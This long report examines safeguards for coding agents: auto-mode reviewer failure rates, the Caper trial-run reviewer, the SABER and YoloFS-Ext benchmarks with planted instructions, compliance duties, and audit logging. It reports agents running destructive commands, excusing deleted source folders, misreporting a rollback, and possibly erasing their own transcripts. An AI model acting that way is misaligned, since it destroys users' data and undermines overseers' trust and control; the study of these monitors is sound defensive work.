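*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the reviewer on deliberately difficult cases. The researchers, some of whom also ran the study of vague maintenance requests described earlier, wrote 128 requests to delete old branches, cancel jobs, restart services or remove stored files. The requests varied in how precisely they named the target, how many things they might cover, and whether they involved production. Each simulated system contained items the user had authorised the agent to change alongside similar ones it was supposed to leave alone.

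Claude Sonnet 4.6, running in auto mode, attempted 253 actions that would change something. The headline false-negative rate of 81.0% is a share of the unsafe actions, not of all 253:

| | Allowed | Blocked | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 115 | 27 | 142 |
| Safe | 89 | 22 | 111 |

Auto mode allowed 115 of 142 unsafe actions (81.0%; 95% interval, 73.8% to 87.4%) and blocked 22 of 111 safe actions (19.8%).

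Part of the gap between 81% and Anthropic's 17% exists because the 81% includes unsafe actions that the reviewer never examined. In 93 cases the agent edited a file in the project folder, which auto mode allows without review, and 51 of those edits were unsafe. Such edits were more damaging than usual because the simulated systems kept their live records in project files. Of the 160 actions the reviewer examined, 91 were unsafe, and it missed 64 of those, or 70.3%.

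Most of the remaining gap probably comes from the choice of cases. Telling an authorised job from a similar one often requires knowing who owns it, and that information appears in command output, which the reviewer doesn't receive. Anthropic's 52 cases came from ordinary work, where the right and wrong targets are seldom so alike. Ji and colleagues say the two rates aren't directly comparable and don't contradict each other.

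The result also depends heavily on one type of task, removing stored files, which accounted for 78 of the 115 misses. Without those tasks, the false-negative rate would be 64%. A model labeled actions as safe or unsafe, though a person agreed with its labels in 44 of 50 cases. The test covers auto mode as it worked in April 2026, before Anthropic changed the reviewer's model and gave it more context.

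The reviewer was stricter on requests involving production, but not much more accurate. It missed 74.7% of unsafe actions, compared with 88.1% for other requests, and its false-positive rate was 34.8%, compared with 9.2%. Over the whole test, the agent safely completed 42 of 128 tasks with auto mode and 38 with no permission checks. A team whose requests are often vague may benefit more from naming the exact target than from adding the reviewer.

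### Running the command first

A reviewer that reads only text can't know that `make clean` will delete source code in one project and temporary files in another. Caper, a research system that Wu and colleagues published in October 2026, runs the command before deciding whether to approve it:

1. Caper takes a snapshot of the container in which the agent works.
2. It runs the command in the container with the network off, records what the command does, and holds back the output.
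3. It condenses the record into a short report of effects, such as changed files, attempted connections and reads of stored passwords.
4. A reviewing model compares those effects with the developer's request.
5. If the model approves, Caper keeps the changes and gives the agent the output. If not, it restores the snapshot and tells the agent why.

An approved command runs only once, because Caper keeps the result of the trial. The report is usually less than a kilobyte, while the full record is about 60 kilobytes, so the reviewing model doesn't have to search through thousands of routine operations.

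One test case resembles our developer's migration. The user asked the agent to run `make migrate`, which also drops three tables. Auto mode allowed the command, but Caper's report showed the database file shrinking from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the reviewing model blocked the command as data loss without a backup. The agent then read the script, copied the database and ran only the migration, leaving the tables intact.

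### How SABER and YoloFS-Ext test reviewers

Wu and colleagues compared Caper with six existing systems on two benchmarks. One was *SABER* (Hu, Tang and colleagues, 2026), which consists of 716 tasks in small software projects. In some tasks, a file or a tool's output contains planted instructions. In others, the agent can do reasonable work in either a safe or a risky way. In a third kind, the request looks fine until the agent reads a warning in the project.

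The SABER benchmark scores an agent's actions by the commands it ran and the state it left behind. It covers leaks and weakened security as well as destruction. Hu and colleagues tested 13 models without a reviewer, and even the best had a harmful violation rate above 54%. Wu and colleagues used the 682 tasks that need only a shell, and corrected scoring rules that had counted some harmless commands as harmful.

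The other benchmark, YoloFS-Ext, extends the hidden-damage tasks that Zhong and colleagues created for their YoloFS file system. It has 102 dangerous tasks in which a tool does what the user asked but also deletes or overwrites an unrelated file. The damaging code may be in a script, a Makefile, a chain of scripts or a compiled program. Each task also has a safe version with the same request and command but a harmless tool, and a reviewer that blocks the safe version has made a mistake.

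In the table, CARE applies fixed rules to a command's text and uses a model when the case is unclear. TS-Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and Qwen3Guard are safety models that assess text. All the systems used the same agent, GLM-5.3-Flash.

| System | Harm, SABER | Harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safely completed, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reviewer | 19.7% | 71.6% | 17.6% | – |
| CARE | 15.0% | 69.6% | 15.7% | 2.0% |
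| TS-Guard | 18.8% | 94.1% | 2.0% | 8.8% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard | 18.6% | 62.7% | 18.6% | 15.7% |
| Qwen3Guard | 16.0% | 67.6% | 17.6% | 0.0% |
| YoloFS | 21.2% | 35.3% | 22.5% | – |
| Auto mode | 14.8% | 62.7% | 7.8% | 3.9% |
| Caper in Claude Code | 10.0% | 6.9% | 40.2% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 7.8% | 60.8% | 1.0% |

Caper's lead on YoloFS-Ext is far too large to be chance. The auto mode row doesn't show how Anthropic's usual product performs, because both the agent and the reviewing model came from other companies. But Caper in Claude Code used the same two models, so the drop from 62.7% to 6.9% is good evidence that seeing the effects caused the drop.

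SABER gives weaker support for Caper against destructive commands, because much of Caper's advantage over auto mode on that benchmark comes from preventing leaks and code tampering. In the tasks about destroying data, harm occurred in 14.3% with Caper and 13.0% with auto mode, a difference of about one task. In the tasks about destroying files, the figures were 10.6% and 14.9%. Caper's clearest benefit is against damage hidden inside a tool, which is what YoloFS-Ext tests.

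### What the 1.0% false-block rate covers

Caper blocked one of the 102 safe twins (1.0%, 95% interval 0.2% to 5.3%). The twins are simple cases in which the tool does only the requested job. On SABER, Caper blocked 23.7% of all commands. Many of those blocks were probably justified, since every SABER task contains a danger, but the agent also finished fewer tasks safely than it did without a reviewer (48.6% against 57.4%). The 1.0% rate therefore doesn't predict how often Caper would block safe commands in ordinary development.

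Wu and colleagues also tested whether a model could predict the effects by reading the scripts, without a trial run. With predictions, harm on YoloFS-Ext was only 3.9%, but the reviewer blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. Seeing the real effects mainly helped the reviewer recognise harmless commands, which matters because developers tend to switch off a safeguard that keeps stopping their work.

The quality of the reviewing model matters too. Showing a weaker model each command's effects cut false blocks from 53.9% to 4.9%, but harm stayed high, at 33.3%.

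### Who decides whether to undo the damage

YoloFS also records a command's effects, but the agent itself decides whether to reverse them. After each command, the agent receives a list of changed files and can restore an earlier snapshot.

In the YoloFS-Ext tasks, the agent went back to a snapshot in 66 of 102 runs, and three of those ended with damage. It accepted the changes in the other 36 runs, and 33 of those ended with damage. Similarly, Zhong and colleagues saw an agent notice that a deployment script had deleted the source folder and treat this as a normal part of deployment. An independent reviewer isn't trying to finish the job, so it has less reason to excuse the side effects.

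The 35.3% figure is somewhat unfair to YoloFS because it includes damage still awaiting the user's final review, which an attentive user could reject before it reached the real files.

### Cost, delay and remote effects

On SABER, each task cost about 1.9 cents with Caper, compared with 0.6 cents for the agent alone. A typical review took 3.2 seconds, and the container work added about half a second to an approved command and 1.5 seconds to a blocked one. At about ten reviews per task, the total delay is roughly 40 seconds. Most of that comes from the reviewing model, which takes about as long when it reads only the text.

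Like YoloFS, Caper can't undo a deletion on a remote service, because it can restore only what is inside the container. This is why it turns the network off. A request like the one at PocketOS would not reach Railway, and the report would show the attempted connection.

Legitimate remote operations fail in the same way. Wu and colleagues suggest sending the traffic to a proxy that records each request and returns a placeholder response. The record could then show the reviewing model that a command had tried to delete a volume, but it would show whether the volume belonged to staging or production only if the request made that clear.

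A trial also covers only one run, and a command may behave differently at another time or with other data. The hospital could put a disposable database of invented patients in the container, where Caper might detect a migration that drops the appointments table. But the production database would hold different data and might have a different structure, so a migration that passes the trial could still fail or destroy data there.

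## What regulated organisations must be able to show

A hospital can fail an inspection even if its coding agents have never damaged anything. Inspectors look in documents, settings and logs for proof that controls exist and that staff use them.

### Whom the rules bind

Most of the relevant rules apply to an organisation and its systems, whichever tools its developers use. Six texts cover most of the ground:

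- The Security Rule under HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds hospitals, health insurers and others that hold electronic patient data, along with their contractors.
- PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard, applies to organisations that store, process or transmit card data. It isn't a law, but card companies enforce it through contracts.
- DORA, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act, binds banks, insurers and most other financial firms.
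- 21 CFR Part 11 is the US Food and Drug Administration's rule on electronic records that its other regulations require, such as drug trial data.
- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act makes the management of companies listed in the US assess their controls over financial reporting.
- NIST SP 800-53 is a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Federal agencies must select controls from it, and contracts pass many of them on to suppliers.

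Several can apply at once. The hospital's booking software falls under HIPAA, and under PCI DSS too if patients pay by card.

None of the six sets rules specifically for coding agents or prescribes a product. HIPAA's *Security Standards for the Protection of Electronic Protected Health Information* (eCFR) allows a hospital to use "any security measures" that reasonably and appropriately meet the standards, but the hospital must weigh its size, its technology, the cost and the risk. The rule labels some measures "required" and others "addressable". A hospital can leave out an addressable measure if it documents why the measure is unreasonable and adopts an equivalent where that is reasonable.

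A hospital must carry out a risk analysis and reassess its security when its operations change. Giving a coding agent access to the patient database is surely such a change, so an inspector might first check whether the risk analysis covers the agent.

A stricter version of the Security Rule has been pending since January 2025, so the existing rule still applies. The law firm McDermott's *Final action on HIPAA Security Rule modifications now projected for July 2027* (2026) reports that the government has reclassified the stricter version as a long-term action, and in November the EHR Association's *HIPAA Security NPRM “Authoritative Sources”* (2026) still described it as delayed. The new HIPAA rule in GAO's *Department of Health and Human Services*, from December 2026, is a separate privacy rule. PCI DSS 4.0.1, from June 2024, was still the current version when the PCI Security Standards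 Council's *Request for Comments (RFC) Instructions* (2026) invited feedback on it this summer.

The PCI Security Standards Council has also published guidance on AI. Its *AI Principles* adds no requirements, but it confirms that using AI doesn't exempt anyone from the existing ones.

### Authorised and tested change

PCI DSS has the most specific rule on system changes. The rule, reproduced in WithPCI's *Requirement 6.5.1*, requires an organisation's procedures for every change to a production system to include a reason, an assessment of the security impact, testing, a way to recover from failure, and "Documented change approval by authorized parties".

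The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024) also sets out how an assessor should check this. The assessor picks recent changes in production and traces each one back to its paperwork. Suppose the agent has run our developer's migration on a production database that holds card data. If the assessor finds the new column but no request, test result or approval for it, the company fails the check, even though the migration worked.

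A click on a permission prompt would supply only the missing approval, and only if the company had authorised that developer to approve production changes. It is simpler to make a deployment system the only route into production and have it reject any migration that lacks a request, test results or approval.

DORA imposes a similarly broad duty, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1774* (2024) sets out in detail. Its article on change management, which Advisera's *Article 17* reproduces, covers "all changes to software, hardware, firmware components, systems, or security parameters". A bank could reasonably count an agent's permission rules among its security parameters. If so, a developer needs approval to add an allow rule for production commands.

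HIPAA has no specific requirement for change control. Its closest provision is an addressable measure on "control of access to software programs for testing and revision", in a standard on physical access to buildings. A hospital must protect patient data from "improper alteration or destruction", and change control is an obvious way to do that, but the hospital can choose another method.

Sarbanes-Oxley doesn't mention software changes either. Auditors look at them because an unreviewed change to a billing or accounting program could make the financial statements wrong. They would look at the booking software only if it sent data to such a program and the hospital belonged to a listed company. Part 11 requires organisations to validate systems that hold regulated records, which means showing that the systems work as intended. Inspectors may well look for new validation after a significant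 change.

Where a rule requires testing, the evidence should come from the system that ran the tests. An agent's own summary is weaker evidence, because it can be wrong. At SaaStr, the agent reported that a rollback wouldn't work, but the rollback worked.

### Separation of author and approver

Article 17 requires banks to have "mechanisms to ensure the independence of the functions that approve changes" from those that request and implement them. When our developer asks for a migration and the agent runs it under the developer's account, the developer's side has both requested and implemented the change. The developer's own "Yes" therefore doesn't count as approval, which has to come from someone else.

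The text refers to functions, not individual people, so it is somewhat unclear whether a colleague on the same team is independent enough. Smaller firms under DORA's simplified framework have a lighter duty. According to Advisera's *Article 38*, they need a documented procedure to ensure that all changes are recorded and controlled, but the article has no independence clause like Article 17's.

PCI DSS requires at least three people to be involved when a company reviews code manually. The reviewer must be someone other than the "originating code author", and a manager must approve the result before release. That manager must have formal responsibility for releases and must not have written or reviewed the code. This rule doesn't apply to automated code review, which the standard also allows.

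However changes are reviewed, production and pre-production roles must be separate, so that "only reviewed and approved changes are deployed". The PCI Security Standards Council explains that two people would then have to collude to hide something. Small teams can instead use other procedures that keep people accountable, such as giving developers a separate account with fewer privileges for work in production.

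When a coding agent writes a script, it is harder to identify the author. The developer using the agent might read the script carefully and claim to be an independent reviewer, since the agent wrote it. The standard doesn't settle this. But the developer chose the task, gave the instructions and wants the work finished, so a cautious company would treat the developer as the author and find another reviewer.

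In its guidance, the Council advises against using AI for roles that involve formally accepting responsibility, including "management-level authorization or approvals", which suggests that an automated reviewer shouldn't be the approver. It also recommends that a human be involved somewhere in creating and deploying software. Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review can still block dangerous commands and inform a human decision. They don't replace PCI DSS's code review, because they check whether a command is safe to run and don't search the code for vulnerabilities.

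The guidance is fairly permissive about how much a single human approval can cover. Depending on the risk, a responsible person might give one blanket approval for an AI system to patch many machines, or approve each machine separately. Blanket approval makes sense for routine patches that are easy to reverse, but would be hard to defend for a script that drops tables.

Dual authorization is the control in NIST's catalogue that best fits destructive commands. It requires two authorised people to approve certain actions, chosen by the organisation, before a system carries them out. Other versions of the control cover system changes and the deletion of backups and audit records, so an agency could require two people to approve `terraform destroy` and the removal of a snapshot. NIST's low, moderate and high baselines, the standard sets of controls that agencies start from, don't include dual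 authorization, so an agency has to add it. The moderate and high baselines do include separation of duties, a broader control.

HIPAA doesn't require different people to write and approve a change. Under Sarbanes-Oxley, that requirement comes from auditors, who want assurance that nobody can change a financial program alone and hide the result.

### Limited access

Agents normally inherit their user's access, which several of these rules make hard to justify. HIPAA's access control standard, as given in eCFR's *Technical safeguards*, allows access "only to those persons or software programs that have been granted access rights". On a natural reading, a hospital should set the agent's access rights separately from the developer's. The hospital could argue that the agent is just the developer's tool, like a text editor. That argument is weaker for an agent that chooses its own commands, but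 the rule doesn't settle the question.

NIST's version of least privilege more clearly covers coding agents, because it applies to processes acting on behalf of users as well as to users. DORA similarly requires financial firms to allow only the access needed for legitimate and approved functions.

PCI DSS goes into more detail:

- Accounts that belong to applications and systems may have only the privileges they need to operate.
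- An authorised person must approve each account's privileges, and the company must keep a record of the approval.
- Management must review user accounts at least every six months, and accounts for applications and systems at intervals based on a risk analysis.
- Access controls must separate production from staging and other test environments.
- Only the responsible administrators may query a database of stored card data directly.
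- Staging environments may not contain live card numbers unless they have the same protection as production.

The rule about direct queries matters when an agent reads a few rows to find out why a migration fails. If the table holds card data, the developer probably shouldn't be able to query it directly, and neither should the agent. In staging, the agent should normally see only fake card numbers, which also limits what it could accidentally send to the model provider.

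The Council's AI guidance recommends giving an AI system its own credentials, which the organisation can track and revoke. A token that covers a whole account, like the one at PocketOS, would be hard to justify under either the guidance or the standard.

An assessor checks access by examining the settings of the system that holds the data. A list of deny rules in Claude Code is weak evidence because another program could use the same login. Better evidence would be the agent account's permissions in the database, a record of their approval, and a test showing that the agent's staging credential does not work in production.

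### Records that point to a person

HIPAA requires mechanisms that "record and examine activity" in systems with patient data, so a log that nobody looks at doesn't meet the standard. A separate provision requires regular reviews of audit logs and similar records. Unlike HIPAA, PCI DSS lists what a log entry should contain, and it also requires companies to review important logs every day.

PCI DSS requires companies to prevent people from modifying logs and to promptly copy the logs to a central server or another place where they are hard to alter. Software must also raise an alert if someone changes existing entries. The session file that Claude Code saves in the developer's home directory can't meet these rules on its own.

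Every user needs a unique ID, so that "all actions by all users are attributable to an individual". If the agent works under our developer's login, the company arguably meets this requirement, because the database log identifies the developer. But the log doesn't show which commands came from the developer and which came from the agent. Giving the agent its own account separates the two, but then the log no longer shows who started the agent. The company therefore also needs a record that links each agent session to a person. The Council's guidance recommends that actions be traceable to the AI system and that one human be responsible for them.

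Part 11 explicitly requires a secure, computer-generated audit trail that shows the date and time of each entry or action that creates, changes or deletes a regulated record. Changes must not hide the earlier information. In many systems, the application writes this trail when someone edits a record on screen, so a migration that changes the database directly may alter trial data without leaving an entry. An organisation with such a system would need to log changes in the database as well, or ban direct changes.

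PCI DSS's list of log details includes the user, the time and the affected data, but not prompts or models. HIPAA doesn't list any log details. The Council's AI guidance recommends logging prompts and reasoning, but only "where possible". Platform Engineering overstates these duties in an article promoting a white paper produced with the software vendor Coder, which claims that financial and government regulators require "full attribution of agent actions to specific prompts, models, and approval workflows". A bank that keeps no prompts isn't automatically in breach, although it may struggle to explain why an agent deleted something.

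Organisations may also need to record blocked commands. HIPAA defines a security incident as including the *attempted* unauthorised destruction of information, and hospitals must document security incidents and their outcomes. Read literally, the definition covers an agent that tries to delete patient records without authority, even if a rule stops it.

The periods for keeping records vary widely:

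| Text | What the organisation keeps | For how long |
|---|---|---|
| PCI DSS | Audit logs | 12 months, with the latest three immediately available |
| HIPAA | Documentation the Security Rule requires, such as incident records | Six years from its creation or from when it was last in effect |
| Part 11 | Audit trails | At least as long as the record they describe |
| DORA | Logs | A period the firm sets |

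HIPAA's six-year retention provision doesn't mention logs, so applying it to all logs, as organisations often do, is a cautious reading. The seven-year period associated with Sarbanes-Oxley applies to the papers of a company's outside auditors, not to records of the commands its developers run.

### Recoverable data

HIPAA is most direct about backups. Hospitals must have procedures to "create and maintain retrievable exact copies" of electronic patient data and to "restore any loss of data", as well as a plan to keep critical processes running during an emergency. The rule's examples include fire, vandalism and system failure, but it covers any occurrence that damages the systems, so a deletion by an agent would count.

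If one request deletes both the database and its backups, as PocketOS at first believed had happened, the hospital no longer has the "retrievable" copies that HIPAA requires. HIPAA doesn't specify a separate account for backups, but a hospital without one would have to explain how its copies would survive such a request.

HIPAA also doesn't specify how old a backup may be. The hospital has to judge whether it can accept losing a day's entries or needs point-in-time recovery. It would base that judgement on an assessment of which applications and data are most critical, which is an addressable measure. Testing the plan is also addressable, so a hospital that never practises a restore would need to document its reason, which would be hard to justify for a patient database.

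DORA is stricter on both points. Financial firms must test their backup and recovery procedures periodically. When they restore data on their own systems, those systems must be physically and logically separate from the original system. Firms decide how often to back up data based on how critical and confidential it is.

PCI DSS has a narrower recovery requirement. Each change must have procedures to "return to a secure state" if something fails. For our developer's migration, this could mean a tested script that reverses the change or a snapshot taken just before it. Without such procedures, recovery may depend on luck, as it did at DataTalks.Club.

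A backup schedule shows only that the organisation intends to make copies. A dated report from a practice restore is much better evidence, especially if it records how long the restore took and which data was missing.

### When the EU AI Act applies

Unlike the other texts, the AI Act regulates AI systems themselves. Its logging and human oversight duties apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These systems must be able to record events automatically, and their design must let people oversee and stop them. Organisations that use them must assign competent people to oversee them, and must keep the logs under their control for at least six months.

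A system can be high-risk because it has a purpose listed in Annex III, such as choosing job applicants or assessing creditworthiness, or because it is part of a product that certain EU safety laws cover, such as a medical device. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2028 for the products, so neither set of duties is in force in December 2026.

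Even after those dates, an ordinary coding agent won't be high-risk just because a hospital or bank uses it. Three cases show where the line falls:

- A hospital in the EU uses an agent to repair an AI system that sorts emergency patients by urgency. The sorting system is high-risk and needs logs and human oversight, but the agent that edits its code is not.
- A power company's engineers use an agent to write software for the electricity grid. Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, but the regulation explains that these don't include systems intended solely for user assistance, automation or convenience. The answer could change if the supplier intends the agent to prevent dangerous faults.
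- A company uses its coding agent to grade programmers' performance. Annex III covers the monitoring and evaluation of workers, so this use could make the system high-risk. The company might also take on the duties of a provider because it gave the system a new purpose.

High-risk systems on the market before the relevant date fall under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and users of systems intended for public authorities, which could include some public hospitals, have until 2 August 2030 to comply.

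### From duty to evidence

None of the provisions described here requires an organisation to track what its coding agents cost. HIPAA mentions only the cost of security measures, as one factor in choosing them.

In the table, "explicit" means the text contains the duty in general terms. Applying that duty to a coding agent still takes interpretation, and an inspector may want more evidence than the table lists.

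| Duty | Basis | Control on the agent | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorised and tested change | Explicit in PCI DSS, DORA and NIST. Auditors' reading of Sarbanes-Oxley. One possible measure under HIPAA | The agent has no production login, and a deployment system applies approved changes | The request, test results and approval for a sample of production changes |
| Separate author and approver | Explicit in DORA, PCI DSS and NIST, with exceptions. Auditors' reading of Sarbanes-Oxley | The person who started the agent can't approve its change | A record with both names, and a test in which self-approval fails |
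| Limited access | Explicit in HIPAA, PCI DSS, DORA, Part 11 and NIST. Auditors' reading of Sarbanes-Oxley | The agent has its own account, limited to staging | The account's permissions, their approval and latest review, and a refused attempt to reach production |
| Attributable records | Explicit in HIPAA, PCI DSS, Part 11 and NIST. Recording prompts is guidance only | Logs go to a store that neither the developer nor the agent can edit | One database change traced to an agent session and the person who started it |
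| Recoverable data | Explicit in HIPAA, DORA and NIST. PCI DSS requires a recovery procedure for each change | The agent's credentials can't delete the backups | A dated report from a practice restore, with the time taken and any missing data |

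## Activity logs as evidence

When a database table disappears, the hospital needs to know what deleted it, who asked for the work and who allowed the command. Claude Code and Codex can both produce records that help, but neither sends them to the hospital's monitoring system by default, and even when they are sent, the agent's log covers only part of what happened.

### Transcripts, telemetry and audit trails

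A chat transcript contains the conversation between the developer and the agent, including tool calls and their results. It's often the fullest record, but Claude Code saves it mainly so the developer can resume a session, and the file belongs to the developer's own account.

Telemetry is a stream of short records that a tool sends to a monitoring system. A record might show that a session ran a shell command and that it succeeded after four seconds. Companies also use telemetry to track errors, usage and cost, so it often leaves out what the developer and the agent wrote.

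An audit trail is a protected record of who did what, when and with whose approval. Neither coding tool produces a complete one, so the hospital has to build it by combining the agent's telemetry with logs from the database, the cloud provider and the deployment system, and storing them where developers and agents can't edit them.

### What an investigator needs

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists what an agent's log should contain, including the request behind each action, the inputs and outputs of each tool, and the decision to allow it. For a deleted table, an investigator needs roughly these fields:

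| Field | Question it answers | Best source |
|---|---|---|
| Person | Who started the agent? | The login to the coding tool |
| Agent and session | Did an agent send the command, and in which session? | Agent log |
| Original request | What did the person ask for? | Agent log |
| Exact command | What did the agent run? | Agent log |
| Decision and its source | Who or what allowed the command? | Agent log, or the deployment system if a colleague approved it |
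| Target | Which database did it reach? | Database log |
| Result | What changed? | Database log |
| Time | In what order did things happen? | All the logs, with synchronised clocks |

The agent's log is poor evidence of what a command acted on and what it did. For example, the log may show that `npm run migrate` succeeded, but this only means that the command finished without reporting an error. It doesn't show which database the command changed or what the changes were.

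Investigators often match entries in two logs by time. If the clock on the developer's laptop runs a minute fast, the agent's command may appear to start after the deletion it caused. Matching entries by an ID recorded in both logs is more reliable.

### What Claude Code can export

Both tools can export records through OpenTelemetry, a standard format that lets one monitoring system collect data from many programs. Anthropic's *Monitoring* describes the settings for Claude Code, which an administrator can impose on everyone through managed settings:

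```
CLAUDE_CODE_ENABLE_TELEMETRY=1    turns on telemetry
OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER=otlp           sends a record of each event
OTEL_LOG_TOOL_DETAILS=1           adds commands and other tool inputs
OTEL_LOG_USER_PROMPTS=1           adds the text of requests
```

The administrator must also give the address of a collector, the program that receives the records, and the protocol for reaching it.

With only the first two settings, Claude Code reports that it used its shell tool, whether the command succeeded and how long it took, but not the command itself. It reports only the length of the developer's request. A hospital therefore couldn't tell from these events whether a command ran tests or deleted data.

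The third setting adds the full command. These events never include command output. Claude Code can add it to traces, a separate type of record that links each request to the actions that followed, but traces are still in beta and need their own settings. Traces also leave out the output of any tool call that ends in an error, so a failed command may leave less evidence than a successful one.

Claude Code gives each request an ID that also appears on the actions that follow it, so an investigator can collect every action that came from a request such as "fix the failing migration". Other events record logins, connections to MCP servers, hooks that blocked an action, and changes of permission mode. A newer event records which managed settings were in force when a session started. This could reveal the problem described earlier, in which a change in the online console makes Claude Code ignore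 the deny rules on every laptop.

If the developer signs in with a Claude account, Anthropic includes the account's email address in each event. If the company uses an API key or accesses Claude through Amazon Bedrock, the events contain only a session ID and a random ID for that installation. The company then has to add each developer's name itself for its logs to identify who was using the agent.

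### What Codex can export

Codex's export is off by default too. According to OpenAI, once a team turns it on, it sends events for the start of a conversation, each request, each approval decision and each tool result. The conversation-start event records the model, sandbox mode and approval policy, so an investigator can see what limits applied to the session.

Codex and Claude Code both leave out the text of requests unless the team asks for it. But Codex, unlike Claude Code, includes a snippet of each command's output in the tool result event, so patient data can enter the log as soon as the hospital turns on the export.

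OpenAI warns that Codex can't reach the telemetry collector if the sandbox's network access is off, which is the default for local work. A team that changes only the telemetry settings may therefore receive no events. OpenAI's solution is to allow network access to the collector's address. Codex also sends events in batches and sends the last batch when it shuts down, so a crash could plausibly lose the final events of a session.

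### Approval by a person, a rule or a reviewer

For each tool call that needs a decision, Claude Code records whether the call went ahead and where the decision came from:

| Source | What happened in an interactive session |
|---|---|
| `user_temporary` | The person chose "Yes", or allowed file access for the rest of the session |
| `user_permanent` | The person chose "Yes, and don't ask again" |
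| `user_reject` | The person chose "No" |
| `user_abort` | The person closed the prompt without answering |
| `hook` | A hook decided |
| `config` | Something else decided automatically, such as a permission rule or the permission mode |

The last value, `config`, is too broad. Anthropic states that the event doesn't show which rule or setting applied. If our developer chooses "don't ask again" for `npm run migrate`, Claude Code records `user_permanent` once. When the same command runs against production a month later, Claude Code records `config`.

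In unattended runs, Claude Code still records `user_permanent` each time a saved rule matches. An investigator who doesn't know this could wrongly conclude that someone was there to approve a command at 3 a.m.

Anthropic lists no separate value for the model that reviews commands in auto mode. Its approvals probably appear as `config`, since that value includes decisions by the permission mode. If so, the decision event alone can't show whether a model or a rule approved the command. An event recording a switch to auto mode would help, but a session that starts in auto mode may not produce one.

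Codex separates the two more clearly. OpenAI's guide mentions only configuration and the user as sources, but Codex has recorded its reviewer's approvals as `automated_reviewer` since a code change in March 2026.

If a change needs a colleague's approval, proof of that approval must come from the deployment system or wherever the colleague gave it, not from either tool's log.

### Thirty days or six years

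Secondary accounts of how long Anthropic keeps Claude Code transcripts give either 30 days or six years. Both figures appear in its documentation, but they apply to different copies:

| Copy | Default period |
|---|---|
| File on the developer's computer | 30 days |
| Anthropic's standard copy for business customers | 30 days |
| Copy for the Compliance API | Six years, or 30 days with HIPAA readiness |

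The Compliance API lets an organisation's security staff retrieve records of how employees use Claude. Anthropic's *Compliance API coverage extends to Claude Cowork and Claude Code* announced that these records would include transcripts of Claude Code sessions, with a verified user ID and email address. The feature is in beta for Claude Enterprise customers and excludes sessions that run through Bedrock and several other services.

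According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, an organisation can replace the six-year retention period with its own. HIPAA readiness, an arrangement for customers that handle patient data, shortens the period to 30 days. The Compliance API has no copy of sessions under zero data retention. A hospital with HIPAA readiness that begins an investigation two months after a session may therefore find no transcript unless it has exported its own records.

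The file on the developer's computer may last longer than 30 days or be deleted sooner. Claude Code deletes old files only when someone uses it, so they stay on an unused laptop. Anthropic also exempts desktop app sessions from this deletion by default. A developer can shorten the period to one day, delete a project's transcripts with `claude purge`, or stop Claude Code from saving them.

### Reconstructing a deleted table

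Suppose the hospital's appointments table disappears. The hospital exports Claude Code's events, including commands and requests, and has set its PostgreSQL database to log changes to tables, which PostgreSQL doesn't do by default. The migration script gets the database password from a cloud password store, which keeps its own log.

The hospital has also turned on tracing. Claude Code then passes a trace ID to each shell command, and the hospital's script adds this ID to the name of its database connection, which PostgreSQL can include in its log. The combined entries, for a developer called Dana, might look like this:

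```
14:02:07  agent     dana@hospital.example, session 7f3a
                    request: "fix the failing migration"
14:02:31  agent     session 7f3a, trace 91c4
                    command: npm run migrate
                    decision: accept, source: config
14:02:33  cloud     Dana's account reads the password
                    for bookings-production
14:02:34  database  bookings-production, login booking_dev, trace 91c4
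                    DROP TABLE appointments
14:02:35  agent     session 7f3a, trace 91c4
                    npm run migrate: success
```

An investigator would start with the deletion and work backwards:

1. The database log shows which table disappeared, when, and that it was in production. It doesn't show who sent the command, because Dana and the agent share the `booking_dev` login.
2. The trace ID connects the deletion to session 7f3a, where the agent ran `npm run migrate`. The words `DROP TABLE` appear nowhere in the agent's log.
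3. The session leads to Dana, whose request didn't mention deleting anything.
4. The source is `config`, so Dana didn't approve the command at a prompt that afternoon. Claude Code's settings file contains a rule that allows `npm run migrate`, and an event from the previous month shows Dana choosing "don't ask again".
5. The cloud log confirms that the script used the production password. This entry is valuable because nothing on Dana's laptop produced it.

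The investigator can't yet tell from the logs why the migration dropped the table. To find out, they would check the script's Git history and whether the agent edited the script earlier in the session.

If the log did not record the source of the decision, the investigator could still show that the agent deleted the production table while working for Dana, but not whether Dana approved the command or a saved rule allowed it. What the hospital should fix depends on which happened. If Dana approved the command, the prompt probably failed to show that it would affect production. If a saved rule allowed it, Dana had no chance to notice the problem, and the hospital should remove the rule.

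### Alerts usually come too late

None of these records would have prevented the table's deletion, because the database logs a deletion only when it receives the command. Claude Code sends its events every five seconds by default. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so even an immediate alert would have left nobody time to react.

An alert could help with slower commands such as `terraform destroy`, which can take many minutes on a large system. Someone who cancels it early may save part of the system. An alert can also come before any harm occurs, for instance when a developer switches a session to the mode that skips permission prompts. Claude Code only sends the events, so the hospital's monitoring system has to detect the warning signs. OpenAI describes telemetry as an addition to the sandbox and approvals, not a substitute for them.

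These logs mainly help explain an event afterwards. When security software on an OpenAI employee's computer flags something Codex did, an AI system examines the original request, the approvals and the results. OpenAI's security staff then use that analysis to separate expected behaviour and honest mistakes from activity that needs a response. Ordinary security logs would show that a program started or a file changed, but not what the employee had asked for.

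### Keeping logs out of the agent's reach

An agent that can delete a project can often delete its own transcript too, because both belong to the developer's account. It may do this by accident. For example, if the command ending in `~/` had succeeded, it would have erased the home directory, where Claude Code keeps its transcripts.

Exporting events to another computer protects those that have already arrived. The credential used to send them should allow a program to add records but not change or delete them. The administrator also has to prevent people from turning off the export. If managed settings fix only the collector's address, a developer or a settings file in a downloaded project can still disable the event log. According to Anthropic, fixing the `OTEL_LOGS_EXPORTER` setting as well prevents both.

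A log can also reveal later changes to itself. In a hash chain, the system gives each record a short code, called a hash, computed from that record and the previous hash:

```
hash(n) = H( record(n), hash(n−1) )
```

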